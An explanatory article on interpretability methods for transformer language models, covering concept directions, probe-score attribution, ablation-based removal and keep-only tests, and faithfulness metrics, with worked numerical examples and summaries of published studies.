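# Testing which model components write a concept direction: necessity, sufficiency and their metrics

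## Concept directions, components and attribution scores

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A stack of layers changes these vectors, and the model predicts the next token from the result. The intermediate vectors are called activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer such networks, have often found that a concept such as toxicity, anger or the truth of a statement corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, meaning that activations for inputs with the concept lie further along that direction than activations for inputs without it.

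Such a direction shows that the information is present at some layer, but not which parts of the model put it there. Researchers usually score every part by how far it pushes the activations along the direction, then treat the top-scoring parts as the mechanism. That last step needs testing, because a part can score high and still make little difference when researchers switch it off.

### The residual stream as a running sum

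Each layer of a transformer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer consists of several attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) consists of thousands of neurons, which work on each token separately. Neither sublayer overwrites the vector it receives; each computes a new vector and adds it to the old one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own. At one token position, following the notation of *From Concepts to Components* (2025), the stream after layer $L$ is

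$$x_L = e + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_{h} a_{l,h} + m_l\Big)$$

where $e$ is the token's initial vector (its embedding), $a_{l,h}$ is the vector that head $h$ of layer $l$ adds, and $m_l$ is the vector that the layer's MLP adds. Constant bias vectors, where a model has them, are one more term. The vector that a component adds is its write.

Standard code stacks the outputs of all heads in a layer and multiplies the stack by a single matrix, which makes it hard to see that the result is a sum over heads. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head and showed that the result is the same as if each head multiplied its own output by its own block and added the product to the residual stream. MLPs can be split into neurons in a similar way. Each neuron writes the product of its activation, a single number that depends on the input, and a fixed output vector stored in the weights.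 *Weight Patching* (2026) accordingly treats single heads and single neurons as the same kind of unit.

Heads and neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers work with sparse features instead. They train a second, simpler network to rebuild part of the model's activity from a large dictionary of directions, only a few of which are active at a time. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) uses transcoders, which approximate the output of an MLP as $\sum_i f_i u_i + b$, where $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $u_i$ is its fixed output vector and $b$ is a constant. The write of feature $i$ is $f_i u_i$. Because the reconstruction is approximate, the MLP's true output is the sum of the feature writes, $b$ and an error term.

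Many components write to the residual stream. A typical MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the upstream neurons outnumber the dimensions by a hundred to one.

### Linear probes and the difference in means

A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the entries of $x_L$, the activation at layer $L$ and one token position. The weights form a vector $d$, the concept direction. The weighted sum is the probe score, $s = d \cdot x_L$, and the probe gives a yes-or-no answer by comparing the score with a threshold.

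The simplest recipe for $d$ is the difference in means. One runs the model on inputs with the concept and on inputs without it, records the activation at the chosen place, averages within each class to get $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$, and takes the unit vector that points from one mean to the other:

$$d = \frac{\mu^+ - \mu^-}{\lVert \mu^+ - \mu^- \rVert}$$

Palit and colleagues do this at the last token, layer by layer, in two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They use 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples for each of four concepts. For toxicity, they pair each toxic sentence with its detoxified version, so both classes cover the same topics.

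This kind of matching matters because $d$ picks up every difference between the two classes, including unintended ones. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 sets of four prompts on a shared template. In each set, one prompt asks about something fictional or unsupported, which a model should decline for lack of knowledge, and another asks for something sensitive, which it should decline on safety grounds. Each is paired with a near-identical control that the model should answer. Subtracting controls from refusals gives one direction for each kind of refusal. At the layer where the two directions are most similar, their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) is between 0.70 and 0.79 across six models. Either could be called "the refusal direction", but ranking components by one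 may give a different order than ranking them by the other.

The direction also depends on how the probe is fitted. Many researchers use logistic regression, which adjusts $d$ to separate the classes as well as possible. When *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared probe types on true and false statements, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine were the most accurate, while the difference in means did reasonably well. But accuracy is a different goal from finding the direction the model uses. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark explain that if another feature varies in the data and its direction is not perpendicular to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts $d$ away from the truth direction to reduce interference. They then added each probe's direction to the activations of false statements and measured how far the model moved towards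 labelling them true, on a scale where 1 is a complete switch. With probes trained on statements about cities, the effect in LLaMA-2-13B was 0.13 for logistic regression and 0.77 for the difference in means. In the 70B model, the effects were 0.55 and 0.58, and logistic regression had the larger effect in the opposite test, making true statements look false. The advantage of the difference in means therefore seems to depend on the model.

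Neither recipe guarantees that the model uses what the probe detects. Kearney (2023), in *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, gives the example of a token's part of speech, which a probe may recover from late layers even if those layers no longer use it.

### Splitting the probe score exactly

The basic attribution score follows in one line. The stream is a sum, and the dot product of a vector with a sum is the sum of the dot products. Writing $w_c$ for the write of component $c$,

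$$s = d \cdot x_L = d \cdot e + \sum_{c} d \cdot w_c$$

where $c$ runs over every component upstream of the probe. Each gets one number, $d \cdot w_c$, and together with the embedding's term the numbers add up to the probe score with nothing left over. For a neuron with activation $g_j$ and output vector $u_j$ the number is

$$d \cdot (g_j u_j) = g_j \,(d \cdot u_j)$$

that is, how strongly the neuron fires on this input times how well its output weights line up with the direction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, rank neurons for six emotions with exactly this product, averaged over prompts on which the model expressed the emotion in question.

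An average of that sort can mislead in one easily avoided way. Suppose a head contributes 3 to the toxicity score on toxic prompts and 3 on harmless ones, and another contributes 2 and −1. On toxic prompts alone the first head ranks higher, although it does nothing to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. The better target is usually the class contrast, the mean probe score on inputs with the concept minus the mean on inputs without it, and this splits just as exactly:

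$$\Delta_c = \operatorname{mean}^{+}(d \cdot w_c) - \operatorname{mean}^{-}(d \cdot w_c)$$

Here the first head scores 0 and the second 3. Constant biases cancel. If the direction is a difference in means and the contrasts are measured on the data that produced it, the contrasts of all the components and the embedding sum to $\lVert \mu^+ - \mu^- \rVert$, the distance between the two class means, so each can be expressed as a share of that distance. A share can be negative, and the other components' shares can then total more than 1.

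Direct logit attribution, which predates the method's use on probes, applies the same dot product to the model's output. It replaces $d$ with the vector that converts the final stream into the score (logit) of a particular next token, or with the difference of two such vectors. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks attention heads by the contrast in this quantity between inputs and sums the contrasts to score a set of heads. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) splits the margin between two candidate answers and finds +0.66 from attention in layers 30–35, +0.14 from attention in layers 21–29 and −0.11 from the late MLPs. Because the model rescales the stream before computing logits, every term has to be divided by the same measured scale. A probe on the raw stream does not need this correction. In models that also rescale a sublayer's output before adding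 it to the stream, the split over heads or neurons has to account for that rescaling.

A head's output is a weighted average over earlier tokens, so with those weights held fixed, its score can be split further into one term per source token. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) breaks down a sparse feature's activation this way, first by head and then by source position, and calls the method direct feature attribution.

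### Other attribution scores

Several other scores are in use, and they can rank the same components differently.

- **Cosine similarity** compares a component's output weights with $d$ and ignores how strongly the component fires; Kearney used alignments between neurons' weights in a similar way to find neurons that erase or preserve information in the stream.
- **Gradient-based estimates** multiply a change in a component's activation by the gradient of the target with respect to that activation, which approximates the effect of the change without a separate run for every component. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies one version, attribution patching, to sparse features, and notes that it works well for single-token outputs but struggles with behaviour that spans many tokens.
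- **Single-component ablation** replaces one component's output with zero, or with a value that carries no information about the concept, and records how far the score moves.
- **Attribution graphs** trace influence from feature to feature until it reaches the target. Palit and colleagues make the probe score the target and treat the model's attention patterns, normalisation and other nonlinear steps as constants, so a feature also gets credit for what it passes on through later features.

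Ablating a component can give the same information as taking its dot product with the concept direction. Wang and colleagues hold that neurons can be scored analytically but heads need causal analysis. They score a head by zeroing it and measuring the projection onto the emotion direction immediately after that layer's attention output joins the residual stream. Heads within a layer run in parallel, and no later component has run at the point of measurement, so the recorded change is the head's own dot product with the sign reversed. Ablation adds information only if the projection is measured after later components have processed the change.

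### What the split leaves out

The exact split is bookkeeping for a single forward pass, that is, one run of the model on one input. It records what each component added, given what all the others added, and does not give the score the model would have produced with one of them absent. If one sets the write of component $c$ to zero and lets the model run on, every later component receives a different input and may produce a different write, $w'_k$ in place of $w_k$. The probe score then changes by

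$$\Delta s = -\,d \cdot w_c + \sum_{k \text{ after } c} d \cdot (w'_k - w_k)$$

The attribution score gives only the first term. The second can have any size and either sign, because later layers respond nonlinearly. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short technical note, explains that the stream is linear in the writes of its layers, but those writes depend on one another nonlinearly, so additivity alone does not predict the result of an intervention. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) lists normalisation, later attention heads and later MLPs as the routes by which the second term arises.

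The split also covers only what components write at the probed token's position. If one head moves the concept to an earlier token and a second head fetches it from there to the probed token, the first head gets no credit. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* makes the same point about the output, where direct accounting credits the last component that wrote.

Experiments have found mismatches between attribution scores and ablation effects in both directions. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, late attention heads in a Gemma model had a direct attribution of zero, yet ablating them on one type of problem changed the output because they acted through later MLPs. *Steering Awareness* (2025) found the reverse in models that detect when someone has added a concept vector to their activations. Ablating the five top-contributing heads of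 any one layer changed the detection rate by less than 3%. But five heads in one layer are a small part of a model, and a larger set spread over many layers might well have mattered.

So a ranking is a hypothesis about causes, and the components at the top of it can be tested for necessity and sufficiency. A set of components is *necessary* for an effect if the effect disappears or shrinks substantially when those components stop contributing and the rest of the model runs as usual. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) tests the necessity of attention heads by removing their writes and measuring the drop in benchmark performance. A set is *sufficient* if the effect remains when everything else is ablated. Both properties come in degrees, so the removal test and the keep-only test need metrics.

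Neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other. If two heads each write enough of the concept for the probe to detect it, either is sufficient and neither is necessary. If the probe responds only when both write, each is necessary but not sufficient alone. Wang and colleagues note that their ablations support the claim that the chosen neurons and heads are necessary, but leave open whether activating them would induce an emotion. Even if it did, this would not show that those components could produce the emotion on their own, because the rest of the model is still running. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* likewise notes that recovering an effect by replacing the writes of selected heads inside the full model does not prove that those heads form a sufficient subnetwork.

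## What an explanation of a probed direction must account for

Whether a component is necessary or sufficient for a concept direction depends on which effect is measured. There are at least four options: the raw probe score on inputs with the concept, the class contrast, the probe's accuracy in sorting inputs into the two classes, and the model's behaviour, meaning the text it generates. The same ablation can look decisive on one of these measures and negligible on another.

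### Four targets

Consider an invented example. Toxic prompts have probe scores spread evenly from 8 to 12, harmless prompts from 2 to 6, and the probe labels anything above 7 as toxic. Component A adds 5 to every score. Component B adds 2 on toxic prompts and subtracts 2 on harmless ones. If no other component reacts, removing each in turn gives:

| | Full model | Without A | Without B |
|---|---|---|---|
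| Mean score on toxic prompts | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Class contrast | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Probe accuracy, old threshold | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Probe accuracy, refitted threshold | 100% | 100% | 75% |

A matters more than twice as much as B when measured by the raw score, but it raises both classes by the same amount and so does not help separate them. Accuracy at the old threshold also overstates A's importance, because removing A makes the probe label every prompt harmless even though the classes are as far apart as before.

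Activations contain a lot of this shared material. In *Contrastive Projection*, Tuomi (2026) converted intermediate activations of the model Phi-2 directly into next-token scores. For both "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was", the top words were generic ones such as "not" and "more". When he subtracted one activation from the other, food words such as "fried" and "crispy" came to the top from layer 8 onwards. Bias vectors are entirely shared, because they are constants and carry no information about the input (*Every Component Is a Lookup*, 2026).

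Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, rank sparse features by their contribution to the class contrast. They calculate this as the dot product of a feature's output vector with the probe direction, times the difference between the feature's mean activations on the two classes. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) extends this method to probes with many classes by scoring each attention head on how much more it contributes to the predicted class than to a weighted mixture of all the others.

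The answer now depends on the comparison class. Tuomi connects this to a view from the philosophy of explanation: one explains why something happened rather than a chosen alternative, and the choice of alternative determines the answer. The dependence is also a practical problem. When he contrasted a sentence about reading a novel with one about watching a lecture, both ending in "dull", the difference vector gave words about books and lectures. When one ended in "dull" and the other in "boring", the difference vector at layer 1 was about ten times longer, and word endings such as "ly" and "ers" displaced the topic words until the last layers. An incidental difference in wording can therefore give a component a large class contrast.

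Probe accuracy has a familiar scale, which is an advantage. Karvonen and colleagues ablate the features with the highest scores for one class and measure how much accuracy that class's probe loses, compared with the probes for other classes; *SAEBench* (2025) includes the same test. But accuracy changes only when inputs cross the threshold. In the example above, removing a component responsible for 1 of the 6 points of contrast, split evenly between the classes, could cause no errors. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) also notes that a probe can achieve high accuracy by memorising which words belong to which class.

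The components that most affect the probe score may not be the ones that most affect the model's behaviour. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a direction that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using prompts that told the model to answer incorrectly. They split the activation at layer 20 into sparse features and ablated sets of 16. Ablating the features best aligned with the direction shifted the probe's readout by 16% and flipped 6.1% of the model's True/False answers. Ablating a set that also ranked high on a gradient-based estimate of influence on the answer shifted the readout by only 5% but flipped 12.1% of the answers.

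Probe-based rankings can still be useful for predicting behaviour. Alignment alone ignores how strongly a feature fires. When Tiwari and colleagues selected features by both alignment and activation, a criterion close to the attribution score $d \cdot w_c$, the resulting 16 features had the largest effect on both targets, shifting the readout by 40% and flipping 17.6% of answers.

An offset can also explain a change in behaviour. In a run on 800 statements, the set that ranked high on both lists changed 86 answers from True to False and 4 from False to True. Tiwari and colleagues take the consistent direction as a sign of causal control. The model had answered True on 710 of the statements, so far more answers could change to False, but the flips were lopsided even as proportions (12% of True answers against 4% of False answers). Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. A uniform push towards False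 could produce these results without any change in how the model tells true statements from false ones.

### Concept-Targeted Attribution

Palit and colleagues have made the most direct attempt so far to explain a probed direction. Their method, Concept-Targeted Attribution, builds attribution graphs that end at the probe score instead of the next token. If a harassment report quotes a toxic message and the model continues with "removed", an ordinary graph explains that word but not how the model came to represent the message as toxic.

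The graphs use cross-layer transcoders, which rebuild each MLP's output from features in earlier layers as well as its own:

$$\hat m_{L} = \sum_{l \le L} W^{\,l \to L} z_l + b_L$$

where $z_l$ holds the feature activations at layer $l$ and $W^{\,l \to L}$ holds their output vectors for layer $L$. A feature that stays relevant through ten layers can then appear once in the graph instead of ten times. The software prunes each graph to the features that together account for 80% of the effect on the endpoint.

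For each prompt, Palit and colleagues built one graph for the probe score and another for the next token. They sorted the features into those found only in the probe graph, only in the token graph, or in both, and ablated each group separately on 50 prompts per concept. The table gives the intact model's mean probe score and the change after each ablation, with the share of prompts whose top next token changed in brackets.

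| Model, concept (layer) | Intact score | Probe-only features removed | Token-only features removed | Shared features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, toxicity (22) | 102.52 | −61.24 (0%) | −0.70 (100%) | −66.02 (38%) |
| Gemma, sentiment (21) | 28.31 | −40.42 (0%) | +0.39 (100%) | −27.74 (30%) |
| Gemma, reasoning (15) | −21.44 | +5.05 (0%) | +0.53 (92%) | +10.20 (17%) |
| Gemma, truthfulness (14) | 41.87 | −12.03 (25%) | −0.03 (100%) | −38.94 (67%) |
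| Llama, toxicity (14) | 0.43 | −0.53 (0%) | 0.00 (100%) | +0.24 (78%) |
| Llama, sentiment (15) | −0.47 | +2.87 (0%) | −0.01 (100%) | +0.92 (25%) |
| Llama, reasoning (9) | 0.60 | −0.21 (0%) | −0.03 (100%) | −0.93 (58%) |
| Llama, truthfulness (1) | 0.11 | 0.00 (0%) | −0.02 (100%) | −0.03 (17%) |

Toxicity in Gemma is the clearest case. Removing about 190 probe-only features lowered the score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing any next tokens. Removing about 347 token-only features lowered the score by less than 1 but changed the next token every time. Palit and colleagues call this a double dissociation and conclude that representing a concept and producing a token rely on separable mechanisms.

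Part of the result follows from how the features were sorted, however. A feature is in the token-only group because it had too little influence on the probe to survive the pruning of the probe graph, so removing it should not change the score. Confirming this by ablation is still useful because attribution scores and ablations often disagree. But the sorting makes the result weaker evidence for two separate mechanisms. The shared features also count against a clean separation, since they make up nearly half of the toxicity graph in Gemma and removing them lowered the score more than removing the probe-only features did.

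For truthfulness in Gemma, the overlap is greater. The probe-only features accounted for 12.0 of the 41.9 points, and the shared features for 38.9. Removing the probe-only features changed a quarter of the next tokens. Palit and colleagues suggest that the model checks facts partly with machinery it also uses to generate text. For truthfulness in Llama, the probe was right only 55.2% of the time, against 50% for guessing, so there was hardly a concept direction to explain. The probe graph had only about 11 features of its own, and removing them did almost nothing.

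The negative scores show that zero has no special meaning on the raw target's scale, which is another weakness of that target. These probes place their threshold midway between the two class means, and that midpoint need not be zero. Palit and colleagues read Gemma's −21.4 for reasoning as the absence of a reasoning signal, but one would need the score on non-reasoning prompts to know. For sentiment in Llama, ablation on negative texts moved the score from −0.47 to +2.40, which is past zero and about five times as far from it as before. Palit and colleagues describe this as the score rising towards zero, as it should if the features encoded negative sentiment.

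The published numbers don't show whether the drops in raw score reflect a drop in class contrast, because they give one mean per concept and no matching ablation on the opposite class. Suppose harmless prompts had averaged 20 on Gemma's toxicity probe before the ablation, which would make the contrast 82.5. If the ablation left them at 20, the contrast fell to 21.3. If it lowered them by 61.2 as well, the contrast did not change, and the 190 features had only been adding the same amount to both classes' scores. Running the same ablation on the detoxified versions of the toxic sentences, which are already in the dataset, would show which of these happened.

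The indirect evidence varies by concept. For toxicity, a regression on which features appear in a prompt's graph predicted the probe's margin well, with rank correlations between 0.66 and 0.86 depending on the layer. Most of the predictive power came from two features in the earliest layer, one that responds to insults about mental capacity and one that responds to expletives and slurs. Since those words are rarer in the detoxified versions, a real fall in contrast seems likely. For sentiment, the most heavily weighted feature appeared in 87 of 100 prompts and fired almost equally on positive and negative film reviews. Palit and colleagues conclude that it marks the text as a review, which makes it a real example of component A. Oddly, they describe the same feature as detecting expletives in the toxicity data.

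The paper and its appendices report no keep-only test and no ablation of randomly chosen features. The rows labelled "control" in the appendix tables refer to the intact model. Random features are used only to compare how often features recur, with the most predictive ones appearing in the graphs 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. It is therefore unknown whether the probe-only features could produce the score alone, or how far the score would have fallen after removing 190 other active features. The token-only group is a poor substitute for a random ablation because its features were selected for their low influence on the probe.

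### Choosing the layer to probe

The layer where a probe is most accurate is not necessarily the most informative one to explain. Because the residual stream is a running sum, a concept that the model formed at layer 5 may still be easy to decode at layer 20, where no component acts on it. Palit and colleagues therefore look for the "belief point", the layer at which the probe's mean score on inputs with the concept rises most steeply, provided accuracy there is within a few percentage points of its peak.

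The reasoning is sound, but the measure has two defects. It uses the raw score, so a layer that pushes both classes along the direction by the same amount counts as a steep rise. And each layer has its own probe. If $r_L$ is the sum of everything that layer $L$ writes and $d_L$ is the direction fitted there, the rise is

$$d_L \cdot x_L - d_{L-1} \cdot x_{L-1} = d_L \cdot r_L + (d_L - d_{L-1}) \cdot x_{L-1}$$

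Only the first term comes from the layer's own writes. The second comes from replacing one probe with another, and it can be large if the direction turns between layers. One way to avoid both problems is to hold a single direction fixed and find the layer that adds most to the class contrast.

The direction for a concept can change between layers. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Fabien, a researcher at the AI-auditing organisation SaferAI, reports that the gender directions he found at different layers of the model GPT-J could have low cosine similarity. An explanation of the direction at one layer may therefore be little help in understanding the "same" concept ten layers later.

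The belief point is also not necessarily where a concept first appears. For toxicity in Gemma, it is layer 22, but probes can decode toxicity from early layers, and the two features that best predict the margin belong to the earliest one. Layer 22 is perhaps better described as where the model amplifies the concept. Researchers must also choose whether to explain the amplification or the first detection, which may involve different components.

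Researchers who already know part of the circuit can choose more directly where to look for a direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, 2023) studied how GPT-2 Small finishes a sentence that mentions Mary and John and then has John give a bottle of milk to someone, where the right completion is "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write the position of the repeated name, and that heads from layer 9 onwards use it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda therefore looked for the direction that encodes this position just after layer 8, between the heads that write it and the heads that use it.

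### Decodable directions and used directions

That choice relies on knowing that something downstream reads the direction. For most probes nobody knows this, and researchers were worried about the problem well before attribution graphs. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed removing the information from the activations and testing whether the model performs worse. They trained a linear classifier for a property, projected out the directions it used, and repeated this until no new classifier did much better than always guessing the most common label. They applied this test to the final layer of BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context.

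Removing coarse part-of-speech information cut BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94.1% to 61.9%. Removing phrase boundaries did not reduce accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%, even though a probe could identify the start of a phrase 85% of the time. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal reduced word prediction accuracy, although six is too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, leaving only a trace in the last one. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in its training, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about a percentage point. The first phrase-boundary result therefore applies only to the last layer and to predicting words that BERT can see.

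Later work found the removal method too destructive. To remove grammatical relations between words in the experiment with no words masked, it had deleted 738 directions from 768-dimensional activations. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three properties and found that for two of them, deleting the same number of random directions did even more harm. They then tried mean projection, which deletes one difference-in-means direction per class. For fine-grained parts of speech, this reduced accuracy to 65.4%, while random deletions left it at 93.9%. BERT does use the information, but the original method made this dependence look larger than it was. They did not retest phrase boundaries because the data were not available.

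Some recent models still show a gap between what can be decoded from them and what they use. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found directions for relations between broader and narrower concepts in four models. In two Llama models, the directions were fairly easy to decode and fairly strongly influenced the words predicted. In Qwen3 14B, the directions could often be decoded reasonably well but only weakly influenced the output. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) compares a probe with the model's own yes-or-no answer in a single run, and concludes that models can encode which of two events causes the other while failing to express it.

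Makelov and colleagues showed that changing the activation along a direction $v$ can change the output as intended even if the model never uses $v$. In their test, they took the activation from one input and set its position along $v$ to the value from another input. This test can mislead when $v$ is the sum of two unrelated directions, one that varies with the concept but has no effect on anything downstream, and one that could affect the output but normally stays constant.

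Their toy network has three hidden units. It turns an input $x$ into $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second unit plus the third, which is $x$ again. Only the third unit contributes to this output, because the first has no connection to it and the second is always zero. Suppose the network runs on 1, but its value along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ is replaced with the value from a run on 5. The hidden units become $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output is 5, the same as if the third unit had been replaced. The output changes because the patch uses the difference in the first unit between the two runs to change the second unit, which is normally zero.

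Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. They searched the layer 8 MLP neurons for the direction whose transplant would best switch the answer from "Mary" to "John". Transplanting the direction they found reduced the model's preference for "Mary" by 46.7% on average, but transplanting all of that MLP's neuron activations, which include the direction, slightly increased the preference. After they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output, the reduction was only 13.5%. In the residual stream, by contrast, they found a direction that flipped 74.8% of answers and kept most of its effect after a similar subtraction, and they regard this direction as real.

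*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion". Wu and colleagues show that the third unit of the toy network, which is the obviously correct answer, also fails the subtraction test, keeping only 20% of its effect. They add that the MLP direction flipped just 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had defended the continuous measure by arguing that three components of that strength, acting together, would change the answer. The objection to the subtraction test seems right. But the result for the full MLP does not depend on that test, and it is hard to see how a layer carries the name's position if replacing everything in it has no effect in the expected direction. The intervention that flipped 4.2% of answers scored 46.7% on the continuous measure,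 so an unchanged top token does not show that an intervention had no effect. Palit and colleagues measured only whether the top token changed.

Palit and colleagues would say that a direction still needs explaining even if the model does not use it, since they ask what made the concept detectable, whether or not the model expresses it. This explanation also matters in practice because developers use probes as monitors, and a monitor uses the direction whatever the model does with it. A toxicity probe that depends mostly on two features for insults and slurs may well miss abuse in polite language, and an explanation of the readout would reveal that.

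Fabien instead defines a concept's direction by what the network does with it, so information that the network does not use does not count. A direction encodes gender if swapping the activations' positions along it between "her favorite color is" and "his favorite color is" makes the model behave as if the pronouns had been swapped. By this standard, ordinary probes on GPT-J failed to find the gender direction, while a method that optimised for successful swaps did well. He later became less enthusiastic because his method generalised poorly to automatically generated data, where ablating the difference in means still worked reasonably well, and because ablating the gender direction did not consistently reduce bias.

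Another argument for this stricter view is that the probe score splits exactly into contributions for any vector, even a random one, so a complete list of contributors is not evidence of a mechanism. A random vector would rarely separate matched, unseen examples, so when a direction does, some part of the model must have computed the difference. But that computation may have served another purpose. For example, a model that represents slurs in order to predict the words around them will make toxicity decodable as a by-product, and the components behind the direction then belong to a mechanism for word prediction.

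The disagreement matters less than it seems once a claim specifies its target. The class contrast is enough to support a claim about what the probe detects, but a claim that the model relies on the direction also needs a behavioural test. Some directions pass such a test. When Tiwari and colleagues projected their truth direction entirely out of the residual stream, 18.1% of answers flipped, barely more than the 17.6% they got from the 16 features chosen by alignment and activation together.

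## The removal and keep-only tests and their formulas

Once researchers have settled on a target, they can test a ranking of components in two ways. The removal test measures necessity by ablating a set of top-ranked components while everything else runs as usual. The keep-only test measures sufficiency by ablating everything except that set.

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, ran a removal test on Gemma-2 9B, which can learn a false rule of arithmetic from its prompt. After reading 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, it continues 3+3= with 7. Given sixteen such examples, the model followed the false rule 86% of the time. Ye and colleagues then replaced the outputs of six attention heads with the outputs that the same heads produce on ordinary sums. That rate fell to 0%, and the model did normal addition every time. Doing the same to six random heads changed very little.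 The model therefore needs at least some of those six heads to follow the false rule. It would take a keep-only test to show whether the six could add the extra 1 with every other head ablated.

### One formula for both tests

Let $M$ be the full list of candidate components, $S$ the chosen set and $M \setminus S$ the rest. (Papers usually write $C$ for the set, short for "circuit", their word for the part of a model that carries out a task.) Let $F(S)$ be the class contrast at the probe when only $S$ runs normally, with every other candidate ablated. Then $F(M)$ is the class contrast of the intact model, and $F(\varnothing)$ is what remains after ablating all the candidates. The faithfulness of $S$ is

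$$f(S) = \frac{F(S) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

A set scores 0 if keeping it is no better than keeping nothing, and 1 if it gives the same contrast as the intact model. This normalised form comes from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024).

The removal test uses the same formula, because removing $S$ is the same as keeping $M \setminus S$. The share of the effect that survives is $f(M \setminus S)$, and the share lost is $1 - f(M \setminus S)$.

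Researchers developed these metrics for a model's output. In most of Marks and colleagues' experiments, $F$ is the difference in log probability between two verb forms such as "is" and "are". Using the class contrast at a probe instead is a small adaptation, because the formula only needs a number measurable under ablation. Marks and colleagues also ran what was in effect a removal test with a probe at the end, although the target was the probe's loss rather than a contrast between classes. The probe was a linear classifier, which they trained on activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to sort biographies by profession. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier learned gender as well. They found 67 sparse features that affected its loss, judged by hand that 55 had nothing to do with profession, and ablated those. On balanced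 data, the classifier's accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while its agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%.

When the endpoint is a probe, the direction $d$ has to stay the same in every run, since a probe refitted after each ablation could find the concept along another direction and hide the loss. $M$ should contain only components upstream of the probe, because later ones can't change its score. $F(\varnothing)$ also needs to be measured. If each ablated component writes the same constant for both classes, the constants cancel out of the class contrast, leaving only the contribution of the last token's embedding, which is zero if all the inputs end in the same token. With the raw probe score as the target, the constants do not cancel, and unless $F(\varnothing)$ is subtracted, an empty set would seem to explain part of the score. The choice of constant can also change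 the results considerably.

### A worked example

Suppose three components contribute to a class contrast. A writes 6, B writes 3, and C writes 1 plus half the amount by which A's write falls below 6. Ablation sets a component's write to 0. In the intact model, C writes 1, so the total is 10 and the attribution scores are 6, 3 and 1. With only three components, one can list every possible set.

| Components left running | Class contrast $F$ | Faithfulness $f$ |
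|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| A | 6 | 0.6 |
| B | 3 | 0.3 |
| C | 4 | 0.4 |
| A, B | 9 | 0.9 |
| A, C | 7 | 0.7 |
| B, C | 7 | 0.7 |
| A, B, C | 10 | 1 |

Removing A lowers the total by only 3 points, although A writes 6, because C rises from 1 to 4. (Real components also compensate like this, and researchers still debate why.) Removing B also lowers the total by 3 points. Single-component ablation therefore ranks A and B equally, although A's attribution score is twice B's.

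Keeping only the two top-ranked components, A and B, preserves 0.9 of the effect, so they look like nearly the whole mechanism. Removing them leaves 0.4 of the effect, so they seem to account for only 0.6 of it. Both numbers are correct, but reporting only one would be misleading.

### When the two shares add up to 1

The gap between these results says something about how the components interact. What follows is a derivation from the formula, not an experimental finding.

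Suppose first that no component reacts to any other, so that each contributes a fixed amount $v_i$ whatever else is running. Then

$$F(S) = F(\varnothing) + \sum_{i \in S} v_i, \qquad f(S) = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} v_i}{\sum_{i \in M} v_i}$$

Every component is in either $S$ or $M \setminus S$, so in this additive case $f(S) + f(M \setminus S) = 1$. The share the set keeps therefore equals the share the model loses without it, so one test is enough.

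Without that assumption, the difference from 1 is

$$f(S) + f(M \setminus S) - 1 = \frac{F(S) + F(M \setminus S) - F(M) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

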